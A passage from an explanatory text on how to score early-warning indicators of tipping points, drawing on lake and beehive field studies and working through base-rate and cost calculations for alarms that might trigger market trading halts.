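- **The area under the curve (AUC)** summarises all possible thresholds. It is the probability that a system that tipped had a higher warning score than one that did not, so guessing gives 0.5.

The Brier score for probability forecasts is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the system tipped and 0 if it didn't. It penalises a monitor for overconfidence and for failing to tell dangerous periods from safe ones.

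Turnover makes it hard to choose a horizon. In the example of 50 independent endpoints, only 3% of 30-day periods pass without a model change, so scoring only those periods would leave hardly any data. If the operator scores all periods, the forecast must account for the chance that an update will change λ. A shorter horizon reduces the problem, but it must still leave enough time to choose a response and carry it out.

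### Lakes

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, ran one of the few large field tests that included systems without a transition. They used long plankton records from nine lakes. They classified a change as a critical transition only if the plankton jumped both over time and in response to environmental conditions, and had two distinct typical levels. Four changes qualified, which gave 44 series with a transition ahead and 242 without.

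A method that never gave a warning would have been right for 242 of the 286 series, or 85%, with an informedness of zero. O’Brien and colleagues therefore reported results for the two groups separately:

| Method | Data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best combined indicator | Monthly | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Best combined indicator | Yearly | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
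| Neural network (EWSNet) | Monthly | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| EWSNet with rescaled data | Monthly | 0.12 | 0.77 | −0.11 |

The combined indicator measures the most strongly autocorrelated pattern across several plankton groups. EWSNet's high sensitivity is not impressive, because it also gave a warning for most series without a transition. Rolling-window indicators of single series did worst on yearly data, with 29% of classifications correct.

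These results are optimistic in one respect, because the researchers chose the detrending method that worked best on the lakes with transitions. They avoided the Mann-Kendall problem by comparing each τ with those of shuffled series. But shuffling single readings destroys the autocorrelation, so their null model did not quite represent a steady lake either. Some failures may also come from wrong labels, since O'Brien and colleagues call their classification a best guess.

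### Beehives

The beehive study, in which average temperature was a slightly better guide than the usual indicators, shows how weak a visible signal can be. Proverbio and colleagues followed five hives infested with mites and five treated ones. Four of the infested hives collapsed and the other six survived. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that collapsed, but also in those that survived:

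| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Even an AUC of 0.66 is weak evidence, because with only four collapses and six survivals, the standard error under guessing is about 0.2 if each hive counts once. Proverbio and colleagues also picked the alarm threshold that worked best for average temperature and looked for alarms that lasted at least five days. All ten hives had such an alarm in the 20-minute readings. In the daily averages, three of the five infested hives and all five healthy hives had one.

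A change detector did no better, since it found a break in every hive, usually in October. The seasons affected all the hives, much as an update can affect every good in a market. The design also can't distinguish a warning of collapse from a sign of infestation, because no uninfested hive collapsed.

Their simulations suggest that lack of data is part of the problem. Both indicators rose as the death rate of foraging bees increased, but the trend became significant only with about 1,600 days of data at each of ten death rates. A year of data at each rate was not enough, however often the researchers sampled.

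### Base rates

Sensitivity is the probability of an alarm given that the market is about to tip. An operator needs the reverse, the probability of tipping given an alarm, which also depends on how common tipping is. Proverbio and colleagues and Du Plessis and colleagues both recommend calculating it with Bayes' theorem:

P(tipping | alarm) = P(alarm | tipping) × P(tipping) / P(alarm)

Suppose an operator watches many markets for 1,000 market-months, and 20 of those months end in tipping. The first row below shows a surrogate test with 80% sensitivity and an actual false alarm rate of 5%. The second row has the same sensitivity but uses the 25% rate of false rises implied by the results for half-length windows. The last two rows use the rates from the lakes.

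| Method | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate test | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Mann-Kendall test, half-length window | 16 | 245 | 6% |
| Best combined lake indicator, yearly data | 14 | 470 | 3% |
| EWSNet, monthly data | 18 | 784 | 2% |

The chance of tipping in a given month is 2% before considering any alarm, so the operator would learn almost nothing from an EWSNet alarm. Even with the surrogate test, three out of four alarms are false. The 2% is hard to estimate for a new kind of market, so the operator should repeat the calculation with several values. If only 0.2% of months ended in tipping, about 3% of surrogate-test alarms would be correct.

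Alarms that are usually false can still be worth acting on. Suppose a trading halt costs 1 unit, a collapse costs 50, and a halt prevents half of the collapses it precedes. A halt is then worthwhile if the chance of a collapse is above 4%. Over the 1,000 market-months, halting at every alarm from the surrogate test prevents eight collapses and saves 400 units, at a cost of 65. Halting at every alarm from the Mann-Kendall test saves the same 400 units but costs 261, and halting at every alarm from either of the lake methods would cost more than it saved.
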